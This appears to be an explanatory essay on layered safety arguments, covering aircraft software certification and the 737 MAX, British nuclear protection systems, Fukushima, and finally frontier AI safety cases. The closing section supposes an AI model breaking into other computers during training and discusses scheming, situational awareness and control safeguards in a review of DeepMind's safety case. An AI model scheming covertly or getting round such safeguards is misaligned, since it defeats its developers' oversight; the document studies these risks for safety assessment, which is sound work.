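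Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system at this limit has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider that a reasonable requirement because an aircraft has many such systems. Rushby (2010), in *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, assumes that a fleet flies 10⁸ hours and that each aircraft has ten critical software systems. If all ten were at the limit, the fleet would have one catastrophe on average. With 100 failure conditions at the limit, it would have ten. So a catastrophe can be expected in the life of the type even when each failure condition, taken alone, is "not expected in the life of the type".

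The FAA does not treat the limit as exact. It can still accept a design with a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and it may, for other reasons, reject a design that meets the limit.

### Why testing can't demonstrate it

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate and the testers start with no idea what it is. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

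t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the t hours ahead equal the t₀ failure-free hours already observed, the chance of no failure is one half. To have an even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure, testers would therefore first need 10⁹ failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. A test programme of 1,000 hours would give only about a one-in-100,000 chance that the fleet gets through its 10⁸ hours without a failure.

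Testers who start with some confidence in the system can claim higher reliability, but that claim then rests almost entirely on their initial confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, they must more or less believe it before they start testing.

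Finding and fixing faults gets slower as testing continues, because the faults that show up often are found and fixed first. After 40 failures, one command and control system had run for 22 times the estimated average time to its next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A good record with the same development method isn't enough evidence either. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8 per cent chance that the method fails on the next product.

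Computers have since made simulated testing much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this allows much longer tests, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

### How approval works instead

The manufacturer works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft and its systems failed or worked incorrectly. It gives each failure condition a class, which determines the condition's highest acceptable probability and how carefully the software team must work.

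| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |

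For hardware, engineers combine the failure rates of components, as in the probabilistic arguments for the shutdown system. They can't do this for design errors, and complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

The usual guideline for software is DO-178C. According to Rushby, people independent of the developers must carry out the checks for 33 of the 71 objectives at Level A and 21 of the 69 at Level B. The limit for catastrophic failures (Level A) is 100 times lower than for hazardous ones (Level B), but Level A adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks. Nobody has shown that these additions reduce the failure rate by a factor of 100, and it would be surprising if they reduced it by exactly that much.

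Littlewood and Strigini treat such work as evidence that the software has no faults, not as support for a particular failure rate. In their rough summary of DO-178B, the previous version of the guideline, aviation needs a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove that a system achieves it, and so regulators accept a method that isn't sufficient. Some people called this summary a caricature.

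Rushby notes that DO-178C covers only whether the specification satisfies the requirements and the code satisfies the specification. Manufacturers use another guideline, ARP 4754, to address whether the requirements are right for the aircraft.

### Reasons to treat the claim as true

A regulator eventually has to approve or reject an aircraft as a whole, because airlines, pilots and passengers need to know whether they may use it. A fixed set of requirements also tells manufacturers in advance what they must do. US and European regulators have spent decades bringing their rules closer together, because manufacturers that want approval from both have to satisfy both sets of rules. If approval depended on an agreed level of confidence, the regulators could disagree about that too.

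Fixed requirements are also harder to bargain over. If a regulator accepted one aircraft with 95 per cent confidence in its main claim, the next manufacturer could ask why 94 per cent was not enough, and nobody could measure the difference. The regulator can much more easily check whether a team has met an objective such as an independent review of the requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose assigning probabilities to design faults, considering it a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the existing system, saying that regulators were right to approve software without a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can provide one.

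Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices to require are disagreeing about which ones make accidents rarer, which is a question about probability. This is a good answer, but the regulator still wouldn't have to write a probability into each approval. It could use probabilities to choose the requirements, then simply pass or fail each aircraft against them.

The safety record is the strongest reason to keep the current certification system. Rushby could still write in his 2017 slides, *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, that no plane had crashed because of software. However, the record reflects pilots, maintenance, spare equipment and accident investigation as well as the claims, so a false claim does no visible harm if something else prevents the accident.

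### Protection outside the claim

The most important protection is the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. Engineers must assume that any one component or connection can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. FAA (1988) guidance already contained this principle. If a manufacturer thinks a valve fails once in a billion hours and it actually fails once in a million, the aircraft should still survive the failure.

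The FAA allows a few exceptions, for example where any experienced engineer would agree that a failure could not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for such an exception. They must also treat several failures as one if they can't show that the failures are independent. This helps prevent the shared mistakes that weaken a chain of claims.

The 2024 amendment to the rule deals with hidden failures, which nobody notices until something else breaks. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges that the earlier rules could allow an aircraft to fly with a hidden failure that left it one more failure away from a catastrophe. Suppose a backup pump is broken and undetected for one thousandth of the time. To keep the probability of losing both pumps at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the main pump must fail no more than about once in a million hours.

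The amended rule also limits each part separately, so a manufacturer can't make up for a very unreliable main pump by checking the backup constantly. This is close to a fallback claim, because it limits the risk on flights where one protection has already failed.

After approval, airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators examine them, and the regulator can order corrections through the airworthiness directives described earlier. In January 2013 the FAA temporarily grounded the Boeing 787 because of battery problems. This monitoring works best when a fault gives some warning before it kills anyone.

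All these protections depend on other judgements. In particular, the rule on single failures applies only if the manufacturer has recognised that the failure would be catastrophic.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

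Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, they classified this as a major failure condition in normal flight. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and follow an existing procedure, which included switching off the motor that moved the tail stabiliser. Because of that classification, the rule on single failures didn't apply, and MCAS could rely on one sensor.

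Boeing had tested the pilots' response to unwanted movement of the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that might cause it. On a real flight, such a sensor could also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots would face several apparent problems at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

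Boeing also changed the design in 2016, extending MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It could act repeatedly while the sensor reading stayed high. In the accidents the software did what Boeing had designed it to do, so better checks of the code against its specification would not have helped.

When the assumption about the pilots proved false, the first fallback was the switch that turned off the stabiliser motor. Investigators in Indonesia found that the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the crash. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the switch and reached their destination. The next crew did not use it, and crashed. In Ethiopia the pilots did use it, but they were then flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand.

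Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA also issued a mandatory correction, an emergency directive that required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. But those instructions relied on the assumption that had just failed, that pilots would recognise the problem and follow much the same procedure.

According to the House committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if Boeing did not fix the software. The estimate assumed 99% of crews would respond correctly. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded it only after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

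The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the nose gets too high. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. These changes limit the harm even if the crew is slow to understand what is happening.

The mistake about pilots did so much damage because it affected both the claim and the protections behind it. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the probability limit would have been 10,000 times lower, and the rule on single failures would have prohibited the one-sensor design.

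Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 circular now emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and pilot response times, and consider what would happen if the crew responded late or not at all. The circular lists sensors that supply several systems as a possible common cause of failure. But the FAA still doesn't think anyone can put useful probabilities on crew errors, and it still lets a manufacturer count the crew's response as successful if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive.

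### Why the system has worked

Rushby offers an explanation of aviation's success based on work by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. It starts from confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, instead of a failure rate. Write p for that confidence and f for the probability that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is then:

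p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term doesn't depend on n. If the regulator is 90 per cent confident that there are no dangerous faults, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft type will never have a catastrophic failure, even over a billion flights. This is much closer to the verbal definition of "extremely improbable" than to the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a faulty system might fail at once, supporting that figure directly would take 99.9999999 per cent confidence that there are no such faults, which Rushby calls "completely implausible".

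Ninety per cent is not enough on its own, because about one in ten aircraft types would then have a dangerous fault, so the explanation also relies on experience from past flights. Rushby says that, with the least favourable value of f, the chance of safe operation stays well above 90 per cent if past flights make up at least a tenth of the total. At exactly a tenth, the formula gives about 93 per cent, a fairly modest improvement.

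A thousand test flights would support about 9,000 more, enough for 12 aircraft making four flights a day for six months. The record from those flights can then support the next period, as in the earlier calculation for a growing fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate on this basis, compared with 10⁹ hours if the testers started with no confidence.

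Rushby calls this a "rational reconstruction", meaning that it is consistent with what regulators do, whether or not they think this way. Nobody has measured the 90 per cent figure, and an explanation devised after decades of success was bound to fit the safety record. Still, it shows that aircraft could have achieved that record without anyone knowing that the 10⁻⁹ figure was true.

The 737 MAX is consistent with the explanation. Rushby counts a system as faulty if its requirements are wrong, even if the code is perfect, and if we are 90 per cent confident that each type is free of faults, we should expect an occasional faulty one. But the explanation also depends on regulators grounding a type when a fault appears until it is fixed. They grounded the 787 before anyone died, but the 737 MAX fleet flew for more than four months between its first crash and its second, even though the first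 had destroyed much of the reason for confidence.

### What an explicit chain would add

Suppose a faulty sensor misleads a system like MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, which meets the limit for a major failure condition. An assessor is 95 per cent confident that practically every crew would recover. If that is wrong, she thinks that up to half of them might lose the aircraft. The expected rate of fatal accidents per flight hour could then be as high as:

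0.05 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

This is 250 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Even with 99.5 per cent confidence in the crews, it would be 25 times the limit, so the assessor doesn't need an accurate figure for her doubt to see that one sensor isn't enough.

Suppose the system acts only when two sensors agree, and both give it misleading readings at the same time no more than once in a billion hours. That figure has to include shared causes, such as a workshop that calibrates both sensors wrongly. The design would then meet the catastrophic limit even if no crew ever recovered from a wrong action. "The crew will respond" would be the primary claim, and "the system will almost never act wrongly" would be the fallback claim.

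A full numerical chain for every system would be expensive because each fallback claim would need its own evidence. It would also require estimating how often crews fail to respond, which the FAA considers infeasible. Manufacturers would have a reason to argue for 96 per cent instead of 95, and regulators in different countries might accept different figures. If a good fallback claim became an excuse to relax the rule on single failures, the chain could make aircraft less safe.

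A regulator could avoid most of these costs by keeping the present rules and asking for fallback claims only where an assumption puts a failure in a less serious class. For each such assumption, the manufacturer would have to show what limits the harm if the assumption is false. The 2024 circular already comes close to this for slow or absent crew responses. The manufacturer would also have to show that the fallback doesn't rely on the same assumption. The directive issued after the Lion Air crash did rely on the same assumption.

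## Layered arguments in nuclear power

Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two lines of argument, called legs, when a safety system depends on software. However good the legs are, it also limits how low a probability of failure on demand the operator may claim. British engineers also use arguments with several legs for reactor pressure vessels. In both cases the legs mostly support the same claim, so they don't form a chain of fallback claims, but other equipment in the plant often provides a fallback.

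### Two legs for computer-based systems

Inspectors judge such systems with ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The first leg is production excellence, which requires the operator to show that the supplier built the system well, from the first specification to the tests on site. The supplier should have followed current standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. People who took no part in specifying or designing the system should check it against its specification.

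The second leg is independent confidence building. A team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods. It analyses the code, checks whether the specification was adequate and reviews the test programme. The team should normally start only after the supplier has completed all its own checks, so that it examines the version that will protect the reactor.

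The second leg can weaken the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood observe that direct examination of a system may cast doubt on claims about the quality of the process that produced it. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR requires the operator to correct them, look through the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

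If the supplier's process had a weakness, the operator must carry out compensating activities that address it. These activities make up for gaps in the first leg and don't count towards the second. For example, the operator might compensate for poor code reviews with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. To use static analysis in the second leg as well, the operator needs a suitably different method, such as another tool.

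ONR accepts that a stronger leg may reduce what it expects of the other, but says "both legs need to be sound". This is stricter than the design Bishop and Bloomfield proposed in 1995, in which either of two separate arguments would be enough to support the claim. A regulator who insists on both legs will reject some good systems but should accept fewer bad ones.

Both legs support the same bound, so neither offers a weaker claim to use if that bound is wrong.

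### The limit on one computer-based system

ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest pfd justifiable for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, but accepts that better software engineering may support a lower figure. An operator needs a robust justification for any claimed pfd below about 0.3, so even a claim that the system works nine times in ten requires the two legs.

The limit also depends on the system's class, which reflects how important its job is to safety.

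| Class | Usual first claim (pfd) | Best claim allowed (pfd) | Techniques expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | SIL 4 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

In IEC 61508, SIL 4 is the strictest level and covers probabilities of failure on demand from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁵. The operator of a class 1 system does the work required for SIL 4 but may claim a probability no lower than 10⁻⁴. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended a discount of this kind.

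These figures are meant to be conservative, which for ONR means 95 to 99 per cent confidence. For the model of the whole plant's risk, ONR accepts a best estimate with 50 per cent confidence. For a claim of 10⁻⁴, this takes about 7,000 tests without a failure, compared with 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence. If the tests are sound, an assessor with no prior opinion would have an expected pfd of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ after 7,000 successes, which is close to the claimed figure.

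The limit does little about doubt, however, since a change in the claimed pfd barely affects the two-term bound when doubt dominates it.

The limit mainly affects the plant's design. If the plant needs a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴, it must have another protection system. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer. It also cites a Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association rule that an operator who can't demonstrate a computer-based system's integrity with high confidence must also provide the protection by a different means.

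Operators can't avoid the limit by combining several small claims. Three computerised control systems with a claimed pfd of 0.1 each would give 10⁻³ together only if they failed independently, and one fault in software they share could disable all three. ONR therefore allows such low-integrity systems a combined claim of no better than about 0.1 in any one accident sequence.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary shutdown system. Before the reactor started up, The Independent reported that government advisers were worried about undetected design faults in such complex software and doubted that the secondary system would be a sufficient back-up. The regulator refused to let the software operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, according to a minister's answer in Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell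 B*.

The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and Rushby attribute its complexity to useful extra functions, such as extensively testing its own hardware, and report that nobody thought it plausible to claim the software was free of faults. Four redundant channels ran identical copies of the software. The extra channels protected the reactor if a component broke, but any mistake in the program would be in all four channels.

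The regulator used a "special case procedure" for technologies that ordinary reliability methods couldn't handle, and it usually led to an argument with several legs. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains the procedure from the regulator's point of view. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) describes how it limited the reliability that could be claimed. In 1991 the regulator judged that software could achieve a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ if it met the whole procedure, but that nobody could practicably demonstrate 10⁻⁵. Any shortfall against the procedure would also put the 10⁻⁴ claim in question.

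As mentioned earlier, Nuclear Electric originally sought 10⁻⁴ for the primary system but finally relied on 10⁻³.

The evidence for the first leg was about how the supplier had worked. Its programmers followed coding rules that excluded error-prone practices. They also had the program check as it ran that its inputs were within the expected range and that its memory was working.

Nuclear Electric supplied the second leg. Littlewood and colleagues report that it put about as much effort into assessing the system as the developer had put into making it. Independent assessors normally examine evidence that other people have produced, but here they used different techniques and produced their own evidence, so part of their work became a separate leg. This leg included analysis of the finished code, which Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary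 Protection System*.

The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that all this was enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. Other experts also wanted statistical testing, with simulated demands drawn in realistic proportions. They expected it to increase confidence in that figure rather than justify a lower one. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

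A test took about five minutes on average, so the 4,600 tests needed for 99 per cent confidence in 10⁻³ would have taken only about 16 days of continuous running. Creating realistic demands and judging every result correctly would have been harder. The operator and the regulator could assess that effort, but they couldn't work out what they would gain from the tests without a number for their confidence in the existing evidence.

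### What the second system adds

Sizewell B's secondary protection system is hard-wired and uses no software to trip the reactor. Its required probability of failure on demand was 10⁻⁴, ten times lower than that of the computer-based primary system. Hansard (1989) records a minister's explanation that the primary system would protect against all faults, but the secondary one only against "the less unlikely faults".

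Suppose one kind of fault requires a trip once in ten years and another once in 10,000 years. With only the primary system, which has a pfd of 10⁻³, the reactor would fail to trip about once in 10,000 years for the common fault and once in ten million years for the rare one. The secondary system reduces the rate for the common fault to at most once in 100,000 years, even if the computer fails every time.

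If the two systems failed independently, their combined pfd would be 10⁻⁷. Littlewood and colleagues advise against relying on independence, even when the back-up is very simple. They would instead base the credit for the back-up on a claim that it is free of some kinds of design fault, which is believable only if the back-up is extremely simple.

For common faults, the secondary system therefore supports a true fallback claim about the plant, that protection fails no more than once in 10,000 demands even if the argument about the software is wrong. Rare faults have no such fallback, though their rarity limits the harm. If an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the computer's pfd is at most 10⁻³, and can rule nothing out if that claim is false, the computer could fail on about 1.1 per cent of rare demands, eleven times the claimed rate.

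The argument also has to stay valid for decades. In its latest review of Sizewell B, the operator concluded that the plant was safe to run until at least 2035. ONR (2025) carried out 15 assessments of that review. It found 12 areas adequate, including all the engineering ones, but found shortfalls in how systematically the operator had reviewed the safety case.

### Pressure vessels that must not burst

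A second safety system isn't always possible. The pressure vessel of a water-cooled reactor is a thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water at high pressure. If it burst, the emergency cooling system might have no intact vessel to fill with water. Littlewood and colleagues give the vessel as an example of a component that may need the highest safety category for this reason.

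British engineers therefore argue that such a vessel is so unlikely to burst that the rest of the plant doesn't have to be designed to withstand it. They call this an "incredibility of failure" case. It usually implies a chance of roughly one in ten million per year or less, which is too low to confirm from operating experience. Even with no failures, engineers would need about 30 million vessel-years of experience to be 95 per cent confident in that figure, and the world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years.

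The case normally has four legs:

1. **Sound manufacture.** Good design, suitable steel, skilled welding and careful inspection make a serious crack unlikely.
2. **Testing.** The vessel withstands a pressure above its normal working pressure before it enters service.
3. **Fracture analysis.** Any crack that inspectors might have missed is too small to make the vessel burst.
4. **Warning before failure.** Repeated inspections, leak detection and tests on steel samples reveal deterioration in time to shut the reactor down.

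The third leg has a simple formula at its core. For a crack of depth a under a stress σ, engineers calculate the stress intensity at its tip:

K = Yσ√(πa)

The factor Y depends on the shape of the crack and the vessel. In a brittle fracture, the crack spreads suddenly when K exceeds the toughness of the steel. Suppose inspectors reliably find cracks at least 10 mm deep, and a smaller one could grow by 2 mm during the vessel's life. A missed crack could then reach a depth of up to 12 mm. If the vessel could tolerate a 24 mm crack, the margin on depth would be a factor of two.

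The first two legs support the same claim, that the vessel enters service without a dangerous crack. The third still holds if that claim is wrong, as long as the crack is no larger than 12 mm. The fourth covers cracks that grow faster than the analysis predicts. So the third and fourth legs are fallbacks, but none of the four has a probability or a higher bound of its own. Like the steps in the collider argument, they all support the conclusion that the disaster won't happen.

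The claims also share assumptions. Because the tolerable crack depth varies with the square of toughness, steel that is 30 per cent less tough than expected uses up the whole margin of two. A mistake in making the steel can therefore both create cracks and invalidate the analysis meant to show that they are harmless.

In 2012 inspectors found thousands of small flaws in the reactor vessel at Doel 3 in Belgium, dating from its manufacture in the 1970s. The first leg of the safety argument, that the vessel had no significant flaws, had failed, so the operator relied on the third, a fracture analysis, and the reactor restarted in 2013. In 2014 tests on other flawed steel showed that radiation had reduced its toughness more than expected. The operator shut the reactor down again until late 2015 while it revised the analysis. The later legs were useful, but the flaws that undermined the first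 leg were also a reason to check the data behind the third.

### Defence in depth and Fukushima

Defence in depth puts the layers in the plant and the organisations around it. The International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes five levels:

1. Prevent faults through good design and operation.
2. Detect abnormal conditions and bring them under control.
3. Stop the accidents that the designers planned for, with systems such as emergency cooling.
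4. Limit the damage if the core overheats anyway.
5. Protect people outside the plant from a release of radioactive material.

Unlike a second argument, a second pump can cool a reactor. But it helps only if it works in the conditions that disabled the first pump, and showing that it will requires a separate argument.

When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck, too many of the layers at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, relied on the safety case's assumption that a tsunami would rise no more than about six metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was ten metres above sea level.

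The earthquake cut the power lines to the plant. Control rods stopped the chain reaction in the three reactors that were running, and the emergency generators started and powered the cooling systems. Up to this point, the layers worked as intended.

About 50 minutes later, a wave of roughly 14 metres flooded the site. It wrecked the seawater pumps and reached the basements that housed most of the generators and electrical switchgear, and in some units the batteries. Operators lost cooling, most of their instruments and much of the lighting. Three cores melted, hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The fifth level was also weakened, because the local emergency centre, about five kilometres away, had lost power and communications, and its staff abandoned it after a few days as radiation levels rose.

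Adding layers helps little when one event can disable them all, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻². If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years a wave floods the basement that houses both generators, while outside power is also lost. The plant then loses all power about once in 1,000 years, and a third generator in the same basement would barely change this.

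A real fallback at Fukushima would have needed backup power like the generator beside reactor 6, which stood on higher ground and was air-cooled, so it kept working after the seawater pumps failed. Operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe. A claim such as "we can still cool the core if water covers the site" would have been true for those two reactors, though partly by luck.

The primary claim at Fukushima Daiichi was that no tsunami would exceed about six metres. If the engineers had written an explicit chain of fallback claims before the accident, they would have had to state how confident they were in the next claim if the first were false. To do that, they would have had to suppose that a much higher wave had arrived and ask what equipment would still work. The building plans would have shown them the answer, without any estimate of how often such waves occur.

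Identifying a possible failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the calculation and asked for further study, and the plant had no new protection in place when the tsunami struck in 2011.

### How close this comes to a chain with stated weights

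British practice includes several parts of a numerical chain of fallback claims. Operators state a bound for each protection system, the regulator (ONR) asks for high confidence in it, and a simpler system may provide a higher bound if the first claim fails. For the UK EPR, a French design, ONR called for justification of the protection systems' reliability figures both separately and in combination, where shared mistakes matter most.

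Regulators don't say how much confidence the production excellence leg provides, or how likely the independent checks are to be right if the supplier's process was misleading. The 95 to 99 per cent confidence from statistical testing covers chance in the tests, not doubt about whether the tests were realistic. A research report for ONR recommended developing guidance on how the independent checks could support best-estimate figures for software, so estimating a probability from evidence of good work still relied heavily on judgement.

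The models of two-legged arguments described earlier could combine such weights, but their inputs are hard to estimate. In its 2023 guide, ONR prefers deterministic evidence for software, supported by numbers where appropriate.

Adding a modest fallback claim about the software itself could take little work. For the rare faults at Sizewell B, suppose the assessor has 99 per cent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ and, if that claim is false, 90 per cent confidence that the computer still works at least nine times in ten. The fallback claim lowers the upper bound on the probability of failure at the next rare demand from 0.011 to about 0.003. Twenty-two realistic trials without a failure would, on their own, support such a claim with 90 per cent confidence. The trials would have to remain trustworthy even if both legs proved misleading, so the test conditions should not come from the supplier's specification.

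### Cost, duplication and weak first legs

The additional evidence is expensive. Littlewood and colleagues judged the work on Sizewell B very costly for each safety function, given the rather modest reliability that the safety case finally claimed. They contrast the plant's independent assessment with defence projects that try to keep such work to a few per cent of the development budget. The need for evidence can also restrict operators after approval. At Darlington in Canada, the operator couldn't change the protection software after commissioning because nobody could feasibly show that a change would be harmless.

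Complaints about cost have since reached the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed a system in which many people can block change but few can bring it about. The government plans to complete its reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. Bishop, who has long worked on assuring these control systems, thought the taskforce's interim report made some valid points (*Nuclear regulations in transition*, 2025). The complaints concern nuclear regulation as a whole, so they don't show that the second leg is poor value.

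A more specific objection is that a second team repeating the first team's checks with the same tools and documents will tend to miss the same faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite evidence that different review techniques catch different types of fault, which is a reason to add a new technique before repeating one already used. ONR already avoids some repetition. If the supplier has carried out statistical tests, inspectors shouldn't expect the independent team to run them again, only to assess whether they were adequate.

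A second leg might also be used to excuse a weak first one. The designers of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor, found significant shortfalls in how the supplier had developed their main computer platform. ONR accepted their programme of work to address them, and judged that the hardware-based secondary system was different enough from the main one. A less careful regulator could have accepted the shortfalls because the back-up was good.

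The rules on compensating activities and on having two sound legs make that harder. But ONR also lets strength in one leg reduce the demands on the other, and without stated weights nobody can say exactly by how much. Stated weights could also be misused, since an operator could raise its confidence in the second leg just enough to cover a gap in the first.

Designers can avoid some of this bargaining by relying less on software. The Rolls-Royce SMR, a smaller reactor design, has a class 2 main protection system and a class 1 hard-wired one. ONR sees strong potential for this arrangement to keep the two layers independent. Because the simple, hard-wired system has the higher class, the operator can rely less on the argument about the complex one.

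## Safety cases for advanced AI systems

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies building frontier models, the most capable AI models, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training, so a company might need a safety case before its model is finished.

A frontier model learns its behaviour in training, and nobody has a specification complete enough for a proof like the one for the shutdown system's code. Developers therefore rely mostly on tests of what the model does for their evidence.

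### Four kinds of claim

Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of argument: inability (the model can't cause a given harm), trustworthiness (it could, but wouldn't), and control (safeguards would stop it if it tried). A developer can also claim that any damage would be limited.

The claims in a fallback chain are ordered so that each is meant to hold if the ones before it are false. The harm in question might be, for example, that a model breaks into another company's computers during a training run without anyone asking it to.

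| Claim | Possible test result | What the claim limits |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | It fails at much easier break-ins | The probability of harm, to about zero |
| It wouldn't do it | No attempt in 4,602 realistic tasks | Attempts per task, to 10⁻³ |
| Safeguards would stop it | All of 459 staged attempts fail | Successes per attempt, to 10⁻² |
| Damage would be limited | It can reach nothing of great value | The size of the harm, but not its probability |

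These limits have different units, so the assessor has to express every claim as the same quantity, such as the probability of a break-in during one training run, before using the chain formula. This probability has to account for repeated attempts, since a model that fails once may try again. If safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100 and the attempts are independent, a run with 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one break-in.

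Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the model can't break in. If it can, she is 80 per cent confident that it would do so in at most one run in 1,000. If that is false too, she is 50 per cent confident that the safeguards would keep break-ins to one run in 20. With an outer bound of 1, the probability of a break-in during the next run is at most about 0.011, compared with 0.1 for the inability claim alone. Nearly all of this comes from the 1 per cent chance that all three claims are false.

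### Strong claims and confident ones

Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies for a developer. It can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, though confidence in such a strong claim may be fairly low. Or it can claim, with more confidence, that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or lives is no more than some percentage.

They present these as alternatives, but a chain can use both. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that the risk is zero and 99 per cent confident that it is at most 1 per cent.

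| Claims | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| Zero risk only | 0.10 |
| At most 1 per cent only | 0.020 |
| Both, as a chain | 0.011 |

The weaker claim does most of the work, as it did for the shutdown system's first demand.

Barrett and colleagues then tested how much confidence a real argument would need. They used part of a published template for cyber misuse, which means using a model to attack computers. The template's main claim is that deploying the model doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. To support this, it includes the claims that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

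The examined part of the safety case had seven components, all of which had to be true. Reaching 95 per cent confidence overall required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each, whether one adds the doubts or multiplies the confidences. A full safety case might have 70 such components, and each would then need about 99.93 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find such levels very hard to justify, particularly for components that depend on future events. They add that the result applies to arguments in which every part must hold, and that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better.

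Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the individual probabilities easier to reproduce. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own, but replaced the experts with language models. Another team can repeat this exercise, but the answers may still be wrong. Language models trained on much the same text may also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

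### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews that safety case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months.

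DeepMind first argues that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. It then cites tests indicating that the model lacks at least one of the two.

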